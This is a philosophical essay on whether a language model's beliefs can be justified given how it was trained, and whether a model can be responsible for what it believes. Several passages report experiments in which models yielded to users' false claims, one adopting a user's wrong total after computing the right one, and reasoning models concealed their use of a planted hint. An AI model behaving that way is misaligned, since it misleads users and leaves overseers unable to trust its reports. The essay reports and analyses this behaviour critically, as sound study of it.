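Natural selection favours useful behaviour, and it affects beliefs only through what they lead creatures to do. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who runs away from a tiger. Paul might run because he believes the tiger will eat him. But he might also want to be eaten, and run off to look for another tiger because he thinks this one probably won't eat him. Or he might think the tiger's appearance is the signal to start a race. Any of these beliefs would get him away from the tiger. His errors could even be systematic. If he thought that every animal was a witch, everything he believed about "that witch" could be false and still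 guide him well enough.

Let $R$ be the claim that such a creature's faculties are reliable, $N$ naturalism, $E$ evolution, and $C$ the claim that what its beliefs mean affects its behaviour. Then

$$P(R \mid N\&E) = P(R \mid N\&E\&C)\,P(C \mid N\&E) + P(R \mid N\&E\&\neg C)\,P(\neg C \mid N\&E)$$

Plantinga suggests a probability of 0.9 that cognitive faculties are reliable if meaning affects behaviour, and 0.2 if it doesn't. He puts the probability that meaning affects behaviour at only 0.3, because he finds it hard to see how the meaning of a physical state could have effects. The overall probability of reliability is therefore 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.41. He admits that the figures are rough and that perhaps nobody can estimate the probability.

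He thinks even that would be enough for a defeater. Suppose you buy a thermometer and then learn that the owner of the factory that made it hates modern technology and makes some of his instruments unreliable. You would have no idea how likely yours is to work, and you wouldn't trust its reading unless another source confirmed it. Having a scientist test your own faculties wouldn't help in the same way, because you would need those faculties to read her report.

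The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.3. If the probability that meaning affects behaviour were 0.7, the total would be 0.69, and the earlier discussion of difference-making causes gave some grounds for a figure higher than 0.3. Plantinga has a fallback argument for people who identify a belief's meaning with physical properties of the brain. He says those properties would be equally useful whether the belief was true or false, so each belief has about a 50% chance of being true. The chance that at least three-quarters of 1,000 independent beliefs are true would then be less than $10^{-58}$. But beliefs aren't independent in this way, because eyesight that correctly identifies one tiger will probably identify the next one.

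Fitelson and Sober, in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, argue that both this argument and a preliminary one contain serious errors. The preliminary argument was meant to show that naturalism and evolution are probably not both true, given that our faculties are reliable. In *Probability and defeaters*, Plantinga (2003) concedes that he confused the probability of reliable faculties given no evidence with their probability given our background knowledge, but maintains that the main argument is unaffected.

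The main argument depends on the principle that one's beliefs are defeated whenever the probability that one is reliable, given one's origin, is low or unknown. The thermometer example doesn't fully support this, because the news about the factory is positive evidence of sabotage. Another of Plantinga's examples fits the principle better. Explorers on a distant planet find a radio-like device that speaks English sentences about things they know nothing about, and they can't tell who made it or why. They shouldn't believe it. But if it had correctly answered hundreds of questions they could check, they could start to trust it without learning anything about its maker.

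People can test a language model's answers without using the model's own faculties, so they needn't estimate its reliability from its origin alone. Training also differs from natural selection because it acts on sentences, which can be true or false, rather than on behaviour such as running from a tiger. A training program that rewards "391 is not prime" and penalises "391 is prime" is rewarding a true statement. The model could still have odd internal states behind its true statements, just as Paul, in Plantinga's example, might have odd beliefs behind his sensible running from the tiger. Rewarding true statements therefore doesn't establish that the model's beliefs are true, but it makes it harder to argue that training must select without regard to truth.

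### Street's argument about value

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) makes a narrower argument about values. She opposes realism, the view that some things are good or bad, or that we have reasons to do them, independently of all our attitudes to them. She argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Most people think, for instance, that they have greater obligations to their own children than to strangers. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel that killing another male's offspring was the right thing to do. Street acknowledges that she has to speculate about evolution, but her broad claim is plausible.

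A realist must say whether evolution's influence on our values is related to the truth about value. If it isn't, our values might match that truth, but only by luck. One could object that people can also correct their values through reflection. Street answers that we can assess a value only by relying on other values, which evolution also shaped, and she compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

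The realist can reply instead that evolution favoured people who recognised the truth about value, because recognising it helped them survive. Street thinks a better explanation is that valuing one's children led people to look after them, and people who did so had more descendants. This explanation is simpler and clearer, and it doesn't require the children's value to be an independent fact. Street concludes that we should give up realism, and she thinks truths about value depend on our attitudes. She isn't arguing that all our values are mistaken.

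Street's argument needs the principle that a set of beliefs is probably mostly wrong if the forces that shaped it were unrelated to the truth and the believers can correct it only by using other beliefs in the set. *Darwin and moral realism* replies by considering a particular claim about value. The realist can accept that evolution and value are unrelated if the claim is true, and that they are related if it is false. So Street's dilemma adds nothing to the doubts that realists already faced. The first half of this reply is uncomfortably like the puppy owner's reasoning, since it assumes the truth of the kind of claim in doubt. But if Street's argument puts all values in doubt at once, there may be no independent starting point, in which case Vavova's principle doesn't require anyone to revise their beliefs.

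The course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another common response, which is that the argument would also refute realism about reasons for belief. It seems much stranger to say that what we ought to believe depends on our attitudes than to say the same about what we ought to do. This response also applies to the objection about training. If a bad origin discredited all of a model's judgments about reasons, it would also discredit the model's judgment that beliefs with bad origins are unjustified.

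### What each stage of training rewards

Street's comparison between explanations suggests a test for any belief that a model acquired in training. The test is whether a good explanation of how training produced the belief has to mention that the belief is true, or something closely connected with its truth.

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write. A model learns to write that Canberra is the capital of Australia because many people have written it, and they wrote it largely because it is the capital. The truth therefore indirectly helps explain what the model writes. But a popular misconception can spread because people copy each other, and pretraining rewards a model just as much for predicting that. The objection that training ignored the truth is therefore weak when the writers had good ways of finding out what was true, and considerably stronger when they didn't.

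Training on rated answers rewards whatever raters like. Raters often like true answers, especially when they can recognise them, so this training gives the model's answers some connection to the truth. But raters may also like agreement, confidence and praise. If a model endorses a user's theory because endorsements got high ratings, we can explain the endorsement without knowing whether the theory is correct.

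Training on checked answers comes closest to rewarding truth. A program that marks an answer about 391 has to do arithmetic or consult a list that somebody compiled by doing arithmetic, so the fact that 391 has factors is part of why the model gets the reward. Even so, the early-verdict model's crude rule would often earn a reward. This training also works only where someone can write a reliable check.

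Experiments from 2025 and 2026 confirm that models often go along with what people tell them, though they don't show how much of this each stage of training causes. Every model that Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla argued with gave way at some point, and GPT-5.1 worked out the right total for some apples, then adopted a user's wrong one. Users also can't rely on a model to report that it has deferred, since reasoning models in experiments by Chen, Benton and colleagues often failed to reveal that they had used a planted hint.

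There is less evidence about what reduces the tendency. Some of the 2026 models that Sokol and colleagues tested resisted the social pressure that had worked on earlier models, so training a language model doesn't inevitably make it yield to such pressure. But the older and newer models differed in many ways, so we can't tell from the comparison which change helped.

### How much a model's agreement is worth

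Bayes' theorem gives a way to work out how much a tendency to agree matters. Let $T$ be the claim that something is true and $A$ the event that the model asserts it. Then

$$P(T \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(A \mid T)\,P(T) + P(A \mid \neg T)\,P(\neg T)}$$

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before the model answers. If the model asserts 90% of such claims when they are true and 10% when they are false, its assertion raises the probability that the claim is true to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 0.90. If the user has pressed for the claim, and under such pressure the model still asserts 90% of true claims but also 80% of false ones, the probability rises only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53. The assertion is much weaker evidence in the second case because the model would probably have made it even if the claim were false.

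With the same invented figures, one can work out some other cases, assuming that the model always asserts either the claim or its opposite:

| Situation | Asserts it if true | Asserts it if false | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has expressed no opinion | 90% | 10% | 0.90 |
| The user has pressed for the claim | 90% | 80% | 0.53 |
| The user has pressed against the claim | 20% | 10% | 0.67 |
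| There is an even chance that the user pressed for it or said nothing | 90% | 45% | 0.67 |
| The model agrees with everything | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

When a user presses a model to agree, an answer that contradicts her is stronger evidence than one that agrees with her. Both are weaker evidence than an answer given without pressure, because pressure makes the model worse at telling true claims from false ones, whether it agrees or disagrees. The figures in the top row would apply again if she asked in a new conversation without revealing which answer she hopes for.

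These calculations leave out cases where the user's opinion is good evidence. If she is an expert whose claims are true 95% of the time, her claim has a probability of 0.95 before the model responds, and the agreeing model's assertion raises it to about 0.955. The claim is then very likely true, but its high probability comes almost entirely from her expertise.

### When knowing about its training gives a model a defeater

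A reliabilist can say that a model's tendency to agree with users makes the beliefs it forms under pressure unjustified, even if the model has no information about the tendency. An evidentialist would be more interested in what happens once the model has that information. Suppose its prompt includes test results like the invented ones above, and it has just endorsed a claim that the user pressed for. It then has independent reason to think that its endorsement probably did not depend on whether the claim was true. It should become much less confident in the claim unless it has other support for it.

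This is a defeater like the porter's remark about the stopped station clock. It takes away a reason for the belief without giving one for the opposite belief, which is why the probability falls to 0.53 rather than below 0.5. A model that reacted by contradicting its users would make another mistake. It should nearly suspend judgment, or look for evidence that doesn't depend on what the user wants.

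A general warning that AI systems can be biased is a much weaker defeater. It may concern other models or other kinds of question, and some warnings raise only the possibility of error. Stronger evidence would concern the model itself, the kind of claim at issue and the circumstances in which the model formed the belief. Even a model with good evidence of this kind may not know whether it applies. For example, if the model no longer has access to the opening messages of a long conversation, it may be unable to tell whether the user pressed it to accept the claim.

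A belief with other support can survive such a defeater. If the model has worked out that 17 × 23 = 391, evidence that it tends to agree doesn't make the multiplication wrong, but it does give the model a reason to check whether that tendency affected the calculation. GPT-5.1's working on the apples contained both a correct total and an excuse for ignoring it, so a second look could have exposed the problem.

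### Facts, mathematics and morals

The objection from training is weakest for mathematical claims that a model can prove. The factoring model's division by 17 gives a proof that anyone can check, and the model's history can't make that proof invalid. History matters more for a theorem that the model only remembers, or for the early-verdict model's crude rule. As Goldman's case of Nelson showed, a belief can be unjustified even if it couldn't have been false.

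Training text is more reliable for some factual claims than for others. Astronomers, navigators and schoolteachers have all had reasons to get the shape of the Earth right, and what they wrote reflects this. But a claim about an obscure local politician may come from a single careless article. A model's training gives little assurance that such a claim is true, though a reliable document in the prompt could supply better evidence.

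Moral claims are the hardest case, because no program can check an answer about whether it is wrong to lie to a dying relative the way it can check an answer about 391. A model learns what people have written about such questions and which answers raters prefer. If realism is true and Street is right about human values, a model trained on those values inherits their distortion, and the raters' preferences may add to it. If she is right that moral truths depend on attitudes, training on what people value might be quite a good way to learn those truths, provided that the relevant attitudes are human ones and that the text represents them fairly. If moral truths depended on each believer's own attitudes, one would have to ask whether a model has any, and whether training could distort attitudes that it had created.

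The way a model was trained can give good reason to doubt a particular moral opinion. Suppose a model holds that a certain tax is unjust, and its developers discover that most of its raters would have had to pay it. The raters' financial interest is a probable source of bias, and someone can recognise this without deciding whether the tax is just. The discovery doesn't cast similar doubt on the model's view that cruelty is wrong.

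### Whether a model could check its own training

A model might try to check whether its training was good by reading about its developers' methods, solving test problems or using a calculator. But it would need trained abilities to understand the methods, attempt the problems and read the calculator's display, so it can't check its training as a whole without relying on those abilities. Plantinga makes the same point about people, citing Thomas Reid's remark that it would be ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him.

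People, like models, can't check all their faculties at once without relying on some of them. A psychologist who studies human reasoning has to use her own reasoning to interpret her results, and natural selection and her education shaped that reasoning. If this made all of a model's beliefs unjustified, all of hers would be unjustified too. Both can still use one ability to check another. She can measure two lines that look unequal, and a model that seems to remember two factors of a number can multiply them to check.

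People have some advantages in making such checks. They can look at a bridge instead of reading about it, while a model without sensors or tools depends on what others have written. A person can also ask friends who grew up elsewhere, whereas another model that a model consults may have had nearly the same training. But outsiders can investigate a model's origins in ways that nobody can investigate a person's. Developers can train two copies that differ only in whether raters rewarded agreement, then compare their answers to the same questions. If they reported the results to the model, it would still have to use its training to understand them, but it would learn something about its errors that it couldn't have discovered by reflection.

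## Whether a model can be responsible for what it believes

A belief is deontologically justified if the believer met their duties in forming it. For example, a person who learns that she tends to agree with whoever she is talking to ought to do something about it, such as going over her opinions when there is nobody to please or asking herself what evidence she has for them. If she can't be bothered, it seems fair to say that she has no right to those opinions. Robert Lockie, a recent defender of this idea, traces it to Descartes, Locke and W. K. Clifford in his preface to *Free Will and Epistemology*, a 2019 special issue of the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy. If a model can't have duties, none of its beliefs can be justified in this sense, however reliable it is.

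### Duties and control over belief

William Alston made the best-known objection in 1988. As *Determinism and Judgment* (Zanetti 2019) summarises it, we can have duties about what to believe only if we have direct voluntary control over our beliefs, and we have no such control. For example, if someone offered you a million pounds to believe that 391 is prime, you could say that it was, or behave as if it were, but once you had seen that 17 × 23 = 391, you couldn't make yourself believe 391 was prime.

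Models seem no more able than people to choose their beliefs. A model will write that 391 is prime if a user tells it to, but writing it isn't choosing to believe it. Developers can change what a network represents by altering its weights, but then the developers control the change, not the model.

Lockie agrees that we can't believe at will, but he thinks our duties concern how we inquire, which we can control. He describes a lazy detective who uses flattery to get put in charge of a murder case. The detective seals the crime scene too late, contaminates the DNA samples, and neither tracks down witness statements systematically nor studies them properly. He ends up sincerely convinced that a particular suspect did it. Given the evidence as he saw it, forming that belief may have been entirely involuntary. Lockie still considers the belief unjustified, because the detective could and should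 have investigated properly.

Critics of this reply, including Alston, doubt that duties about inquiry have much to do with justification. Suppose the negligent detective happens on a clear video of the suspect committing the murder. His belief is now well supported, though his conduct was no better than before. Someone can also do everything one could ask of him and still be wrong. Buckley (2025), in *On the Relevance of Self-Disclosure for Epistemic Responsibility*, describes Doug, whose community's leaders have cut off outside evidence about climate change. Doug often researches the subject at the library, and he concludes from what he finds that human beings aren't changing the climate.

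A reasoning model often has some indirect control over its conclusions, since it can keep working before it answers. If the early-verdict model could have tried a few primes and didn't, it resembles the detective. *Doxastic Responsibility and the Challenge of Doxastic Voluntarism* (2025) offers another answer to Alston, arguing that people can be responsible for their beliefs because they can deceive themselves and can also monitor and control their own thinking. Current models can detect some changes in their own processing, but not reliably. A system that can't tell when it is being careless seems less responsible for its conclusions.

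### Answering for a belief that nobody chose

Some philosophers deny that responsibility for a belief requires voluntary control. Osborne, in *Doxastic Responsibility, Guidance Control, and Ownership of Belief*, points out that it always makes sense to ask someone why she believes something, even if it is rude, whereas asking for her reasons for a muscle spasm would be a category mistake. According to Pamela Hieronymi, the question makes sense because to believe something is to settle whether it is true, so the believer is answerable for the reasons she takes to settle it. Hieronymi thinks the believer controls the belief only in the sense that it depends on her assessment of those reasons.

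Miriam McCormick thinks responsibility requires more control than that. She borrows the notion of guidance control, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed for actions. Believers have guidance control over a belief if they own the process that produced it and that process is reasons-responsive, meaning its results would change if the reasons changed. They needn't have been able to believe otherwise, so determinism doesn't threaten this kind of control.

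McCormick holds that owning a process means having taken responsibility for it, which people do gradually as they grow up. A child comes to see herself as someone others can fairly praise or blame for the results of her reasoning, and from then on she owns those results. She need never decide to take responsibility, as long as her behaviour shows that she accepts an expectation to keep her beliefs in line with her judgments about what she ought to believe.

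Osborne argues that people can be responsible for beliefs they don't own in this sense. In one example, Jane has a brain disease that destroys her beliefs, and every night her brother's computer program secretly replaces them with exact copies. Eventually all her beliefs come from the program, a process for which she has never taken responsibility. She still endorses them and they still reflect her values, so it seems fair to ask her to defend them. It also seems fair to ask this of people in an isolated society that has no practice of holding anyone responsible for beliefs. Osborne also adapts the Swampman, who in his version emerges from the mud able to reason and announces that human beings are inferior to him and should serve him. The Swampman has no childhood in which he could have taken responsibility for anything. Osborne admits that intuitions about him may be unclear, but people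 could surely resent his opinion and demand his reasons for it.

McCormick anticipates this kind of worry and replies that people who refused to see themselves as responsible would cut themselves off from most meaningful relationships, so few would refuse. Osborne answers that a few would be enough to raise the problem, since they would still seem answerable for what they believed.

Osborne's own proposal, weak doxastic ownership, doesn't require any particular history. A believer owns a belief if she holds it for reasons she takes, or would take, herself to have, and it reflects a judgment she would endorse on reflection. A belief planted by a hypnotist will usually fail this test because it has no connection with the rest of what the person thinks. When a believer owns a belief, Osborne says, she is answerable for it simply because she holds it.

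### Whether determinism leaves room for epistemic duties

Epicurus complained that someone who says everything happens by necessity can't criticise a person who denies it, because the denial must then have happened by necessity too. Lockie's modern version rests on the idea that justification requires duty and duty requires freedom. In outline, following Zanetti's reconstruction, it runs:

1. If determinism is true, nobody can reason otherwise than they do.
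2. A person can fail in her duties as a reasoner only if she could have reasoned otherwise.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody's belief is unjustified in the deontological sense.
4. If no belief can be unjustified in that sense, no belief can be justified in it either.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody is justified, in that sense, in believing it.

Like the other self-defeat arguments, this one is meant to show that determinists can't hold their view coherently, not that determinism is false.

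A determinist can reply that her belief is justified in some other sense. A reliabilist denies that justification requires duty, so he need not worry about the conclusion. On his view, if a reliable process led her to determinism, her belief is justified whether or not she could have reasoned differently. An evidentialist can likewise say that her belief is justified if it fits the evidence.

Lockie accepts that there are several kinds of justification and that reliability matters to one of them. But he doesn't think anyone can do without epistemic duties altogether. Someone who urges us to give up every "ought" about belief seems to be telling us that we ought to do so.

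Zanetti denies that determinists are committed to any such "ought". He tests what a judgment commits someone to by asking what they couldn't rationally deny while making it. A detective can't rationally judge that the butler did it and also judge that there is no evidence for this. It seems he also can't rationally accuse the butler while judging that his own investigation was careless. But he can judge that the butler did it, that the evidence is good and that he was diligent, and still deny that he had a duty to be diligent. Similarly, an archer can aim at the centre of the target without thinking she is obliged to. So a determinist can recommend her view as correct and well supported without implying that anyone has a duty to accept it.

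Nadine Elzein and Tuomas Pernu, in a paper in the same issue, find a gap in arguments of this kind, which often appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can". Together with determinism, that principle implies only that nobody ought to have reached a different conclusion from the one they reached. This is no problem for the determinist, who doesn't think she ought to have rejected determinism. Showing that she can't be justified in the conclusion she did reach requires a different principle, that "ought" implies "able not to". Elzein and Pernu find this implausible. Most people can't help believing that 1 + 1 = 2, but that doesn't mean they have no good reason to believe it. And if you were physically unable to hold your hand in a flame for five minutes, you still ought not to do it.

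Lockie links the two by arguing that "justified" has no use if nothing could be unjustified, just as a person who could make no sense of anything's not being red couldn't use the word "red". Elzein and Pernu reply that we can understand what an unjustified belief would be by imagining a world in which determinism is false. They also think Lockie has picked the wrong ability. A good reasoner has to be able to tell strong evidence from weak, and she may be able to do that even if she can't believe anything on weak evidence.

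Suppose that, with sampling switched off, a model's weights guarantee that it will accept 17 × 23 = 391 whenever it does the multiplication. This guarantee does not undermine the model's justification for accepting the result if the model would have rejected a wrong answer.

Chevarie-Cossette (2019), in *Is Free Will Scepticism Self-Defeating?*, is more sympathetic to Epicurus. He aims his version of Epicurus's argument at people who deny free will because they think nobody can ever do otherwise. If nobody can do otherwise, he argues, there are no obligations, and without obligations nobody believes anything irrationally. And if irrational belief is impossible, so is rational belief, just as a table is neither rational nor irrational. He thinks this leaves these sceptics with a difficult choice, though it doesn't refute them. They must either admit that people can sometimes do otherwise or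 give up the principle that "ought" implies "can".

He is less impressed by a related argument about where beliefs come from. Some sceptics say that nobody is responsible for an action unless she is also responsible for whatever made her do it, for whatever caused that, and so on back to before her birth. Rational belief doesn't require this. If it did, nobody would believe anything rationally. A detective who concludes from an earring that the killer was a woman must have noticed the earring for it to be his evidence, but he needn't have had a further reason for noticing it. A model can't be the ultimate source of its training, just as a person can't be the ultimate source of her genes or schooling, but neither fact shows that the believer has no reasons of its own.

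Lockie had seen only the abstracts of these papers when he wrote his preface, so he replies there to a more general charge, that his argument begs the question against anyone who understands justification without duties. He says that defenders of such an account can't just announce that we can adopt it, but must show that truth, evidence and reliability can replace duties in every role they used to have, including when we assess the new account itself. He cites Goldman's remark, made when proposing a causal theory of knowledge in 1967, that whether someone knows something is partly a causal question, but that whether Goldman's own analysis is correct is, of course, not a causal question.

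That is a reasonable demand of someone who wants to get rid of epistemic duties altogether. It is less clear why a determinist must meet it before her belief in determinism can be justified. If Zanetti is right, the determinist can defend her view by appealing to its truth and the evidence, and her critics can use the same standards to attack it.

### Free will in a deterministic system

One can also resist Lockie's argument by denying its first premise. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defends a kind of free will compatible with deterministic algorithms. He sets three conditions. The system must be an intentional agent, pursuing goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning different courses of action it could take. It must also have causal control, meaning its intentional states make the difference to what it does.

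Alternative possibilities are the obvious difficulty for a deterministic machine. List's solution is to distinguish levels of description. Suppose a model has tried dividing 391 by every prime up to 13. Many exact states of the network fit that description, and two of them might be $s_1$ and $s_2$. If $f$ gives the next step that each state determines, then perhaps

$$f(s_1) = \text{try } 17, \qquad f(s_2) = \text{stop and answer}$$

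List argues that "could have done otherwise", in discussions of free will, refers to what is possible at the level where we describe systems as agents. A system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another. For example, a model's exact state allows only one next step, but if we describe the model only as an agent that is testing whether 391 is prime and has tried divisors up to 13, more than one next step is possible.

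This alone would be too easy to satisfy, since a coarse description of a tossed coin also leaves open heads and tails, and no one thinks the coin is free. But the coin isn't an agent, and List attributes choices to a system only if treating it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do. Thermostats and simple chess programs don't qualify, because we can explain their behaviour perfectly well without mentioning choices. So whether a model makes choices depends largely on whether it has beliefs and goals that explain what it does. Smolin and Wilder found that one degree of belief predicts many of a strong model's decisions, which is some evidence that models do have such beliefs and goals, at least for narrow decisions.

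List doesn't claim to have settled whether any current system has free will. In his view, moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will, and great apes plausibly have free will without that capacity. His account is also unlikely to satisfy Lockie, who uses "could have reasoned otherwise" in a stronger sense that holds the past and the laws of nature fixed. If duties require freedom in this stronger sense, a deterministic model has no duties, and neither do people if determinism is true.

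### The argument that models can't make commitments

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, agrees that determinism isn't the issue. He understands free will as acting for reasons and treating one's actions as one's own, and he argues that models can do neither:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
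3. An agent with these capacities has free will in the sense that matters to responsibility.
4. Models built to predict tokens have neither capacity, and so lack free will in that sense.
5. Therefore, they aren't appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

A state has intrinsic intentionality if it is about something for the system itself, however others interpret it. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and when it is wrong it is malfunctioning rather than mistaken. Self-attributed action is action that the agent takes to be its own. Someone who promises to meet a friend understands that she is committed to going, and if she doesn't go, she can later admit that she broke her word. Someone who knocks over a lamp during an epileptic seizure has not performed a self-attributed action.

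Most of the dispute concerns the fourth premise. Keshet supports it by pointing out that models only sample from learned probabilities. He argues that reasoning models do the same at greater length, and that when they generate several solutions, they pick one by its likelihood, its consistency with the others or an outside score. He adds that models that also process images still rely mostly on text.

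He is right that a random draw isn't a choice, but a model might still choose elsewhere, perhaps in whatever makes one answer much more probable than the other. His description of training also fits pretraining better than the later stages. He writes that sampling plays no part in training, but training on checked answers relies on sampled attempts.

It would be the redescription fallacy to conclude from token prediction alone that models have no reasons of their own. Keshet also supports that conclusion with other arguments, in particular John Searle's that manipulating symbols by rules isn't enough for understanding, and Stevan Harnad's that symbols need some connection to experience of the world before they can mean anything to the system. These arguments are serious, but they also count against models having beliefs at all, so someone who already grants that models have beliefs has probably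 rejected them.

Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility, but a believer might have to answer for her reasons without being open to moral blame. What capacities a model would need to be answerable for a belief may therefore be a separate question.

### Ownership, responsiveness and memory

On McCormick's account, a model owns its beliefs only if it has come to see itself as a fair target of praise and blame. Training on rated answers doesn't show that it has, because the ratings, though they resemble praise and blame, adjust the weights whether or not the model ever forms a view of itself. Writing "I made a mistake" doesn't show it either. The statement sounds like an acceptance of responsibility, but the model could have learned it from people's writing.

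Osborne's weaker account is easier to satisfy. A model is normally in Jane's situation in one respect, since it starts every conversation with weights that somebody else has loaded. If Jane can own her beliefs, having its weights loaded by somebody else doesn't prevent a model from owning its beliefs. When asked why it thinks 391 is not prime, the factoring model cites the factors, which are its actual reason, and it would presumably stand by the judgment on reflection. The agreeing model also cites the factors, but it relied on the user's word. On Osborne's account, it doesn't own the belief unless it would accept the user's word as its reason.

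A model may also have a reasons-responsive process without being a reasons-responsive agent. Fischer and Ravizza draw this distinction because someone can have a good way of weighing reasons and fail to use it. If the early-verdict model would find the factors of any three-digit number when told to show its divisions, it has a process that responds to reasons, but it doesn't use that process when asked only whether 391 is prime. On McCormick's account, an agent is responsible for its beliefs only if it guides them by its own judgments about what it ought to believe. GPT-5.1 failed to do that when it worked out the right total for some apples and then adopted the user's total instead.

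Keshet would say that no model responds to reasons, because none recognises a reason *as* a reason. This is close to Boghossian's requirement that a thinker take her premises to support her conclusion. If being influenced by the content of a reason is enough, then some models do respond to reasons on some tasks, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment showed for chains of lookups.

Memory matters because responsibility usually lasts. McCormick says that once we have taken responsibility for a process, we own what it later produces. Osborne thinks that belief itself has to last, because a continuing sensitivity to reasons for and against a belief sustains it. A person can't believe something for only a moment in the way she can sit down and stand up again within seconds. A belief that a model forms in a conversation can have some of this stability, since the conversation may run to hundreds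 of messages, but the belief is lost when a new conversation begins.

Suppose a user says, "Yesterday you told me that 391 was prime." Without a record of that conversation, the model is like a clerk who has just taken over a file. The clerk can check the figure and withdraw it on behalf of the office, but he can't explain why his predecessor wrote it. Many chatbots now keep notes on earlier conversations and add them to the prompt. That would let the model answer for yesterday's claim in roughly the way that people answer for what they find in their old diaries. But someone with severe amnesia can still defend what she believes now, so memory seems necessary for being held to past beliefs but not for being answerable for present ones.

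### Assertion as a commitment

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher of language Robert Brandom treats assertion as a move in a social practice of giving and asking for reasons. A speaker who asserts a claim commits herself to it and becomes answerable to others for it. If someone challenges her appropriately, she must show that she is entitled to the claim or withdraw it. Others may repeat the claim on her authority and, if challenged, refer the challenger back to her. Many claims need no defence until somebody has a reason to question them.

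Committing to one claim commits a speaker to others. Someone who asserts that 391 is not prime is committed to its having a divisor other than 1 and itself, and can't also be entitled to list it as a prime. Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping, in which each participant tracks what everyone, including herself, is committed to and entitled to. A parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things isn't making an assertion, because it can't keep score in this way. It doesn't treat "That's red" as a reason to say that the thing is coloured, or as ruling out that it is green.

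Unlike parrots, language models can give reasons when asked to defend a claim, and they often apologise and withdraw it when someone corrects them. But human conversations are full of defences and apologies, so a model could learn when such words are expected without keeping track of any commitment. Models often give way under social pressure, which suggests that they produce at least some of their retractions this way.

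One way to assess whether a model can be responsible for a claim is to look at what it does after apologising for an error. Suppose a model tells a user that 391 is prime and therefore recommends it for a classroom exercise on prime numbers. Ten messages later, the user points out that 17 × 23 = 391. A model that only produces the expected words might apologise and leave the exercise as it is. A model that keeps track of its commitments should also withdraw the recommendation without being asked, because its entitlement to the recommendation depended on the claim. It should keep what didn't depend on the claim, such as its explanation of what a prime number is.

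A model should also keep track of other people's commitments. If a user says that every number on her list is prime and later mentions that 391 is on it, the model should point out the conflict, even if she seems pleased with her list. A retraction should last until there is a reason to reverse it. If a model retracts its claim that 391 is prime, then returns to it only because another user joins the conversation and asserts it, the model never really gave the claim up. Researchers could vary these situations with unfamiliar subject matter, so that a model couldn't rely on remembered examples of polite correction.

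Someone who agreed with Keshet could accept good results on all these tests and still say that the model was only producing the right words, at greater length. On Brandom's view it is harder to say what would be missing, because undertaking a commitment means taking on a status that participants in the practice give one another by how they treat one another. But part of that treatment is holding speakers to their commitments, and here people and models differ. A person who makes careless assertions may lose her friends' trust and know it, while a model normally receives no signal when a user stops believing it.

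In his work on Doug, Buckley follows other philosophers in taking lowered trust to be a basic way of holding a believer accountable. We stop taking her word on the subject and are less keen to inquire into it with her. We can do this without blaming her. Doug did nothing wrong, but it would be sensible not to rely on him about the climate. Antti Kauppinen gives a similar example of a driver whose reliable friend misinformed him about how strong his drinks were. It might be unfair to resent the driver, but he should still pay the fine.

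We can trust a model less on some subject without blaming it, but we can do the same with a thermometer, and nobody would call that holding the thermometer responsible. Buckley avoids having to call it that by requiring the belief to be attributable to the believer, as a considered opinion is, unlike an itch. Trusting a model less therefore counts as holding it responsible only if the belief is the model's own, which is again the question of ownership.

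### The responsibility of developers and users

When a model gives someone false information, who is to blame may have little to do with the model's own duties. Suppose a hospital's model concludes that a drug is safe in pregnancy when it isn't. The developers may have skipped the tests that would have revealed the error. The hospital may have used the model for a purpose the developers warned against, and the doctor may have ignored a contradictory note in the patient's file. Each of them could have failed in a duty, much as the detective did. Keshet concludes that responsibility for these systems remains with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them.

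*Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2024), by Winnie Ma and Vincent Valton, proposes an ethics of belief for AI. Its main concern is what artificial agents, as well as human ones, ought to believe, and moral responsibility for an AI system's beliefs is one topic within it. The two questions are worth separating, because we can say that the hospital's model ought not to have believed the drug was safe, given the studies in its prompt, without deciding who should answer for the mistake.

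Osborne draws a related distinction between being responsible for causing a belief and being answerable for the belief itself. A mother who teaches her son that foreigners are dishonest is responsible for teaching him that, but once he grows up, he is the one who must give reasons for believing it. Developers are responsible for a model's beliefs as the mother is for her son's. If the model can't be answerable for a belief as the son is, then nobody is answerable for it as its believer, although several people may be answerable for its existence and effects.

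The developers' conduct also does not settle whether the belief is justified. A model may read a study correctly or misread it, however careful its developers were. A company that promises that its chatbot's statements are accurate commits itself to them and must defend or withdraw them. List mentions that some philosophers regard companies as agents in their own right, which can act for reasons and bear moral responsibility. The company may then be committed to a statement that the model believes, but the company's reasons for it, such as test results, may be quite different from the model's.

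### Justification without responsibility

On the deontological account, a belief can be justified or unjustified only if the believer has duties. If models have none, then on this account the factoring model deserves no credit and the early-verdict model deserves no blame, and the account couldn't explain why one reasons better than the other.

Elzein and Pernu describe a five-year-old who works out that 5 × 5 = 25. The problem may be so hard for her age that it would be unreasonable to hold her responsible for getting it right, and certainly unreasonable to blame her for getting it wrong. Yet she ought to believe the answer, because the mathematics supports it. They conclude that the strength of someone's reasons doesn't depend on whether that person is responsible for responding to them.

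The child's belief seems justified, although nobody is responsible for it. If it is, a model's lack of responsibility wouldn't prevent its beliefs from being justified. A defender of deontological justification can say that the child has only a lesser kind of justification. But even Lockie, who thinks that duties are indispensable, accepts other kinds of justification, so his view allows that a model's beliefs could have one of them.

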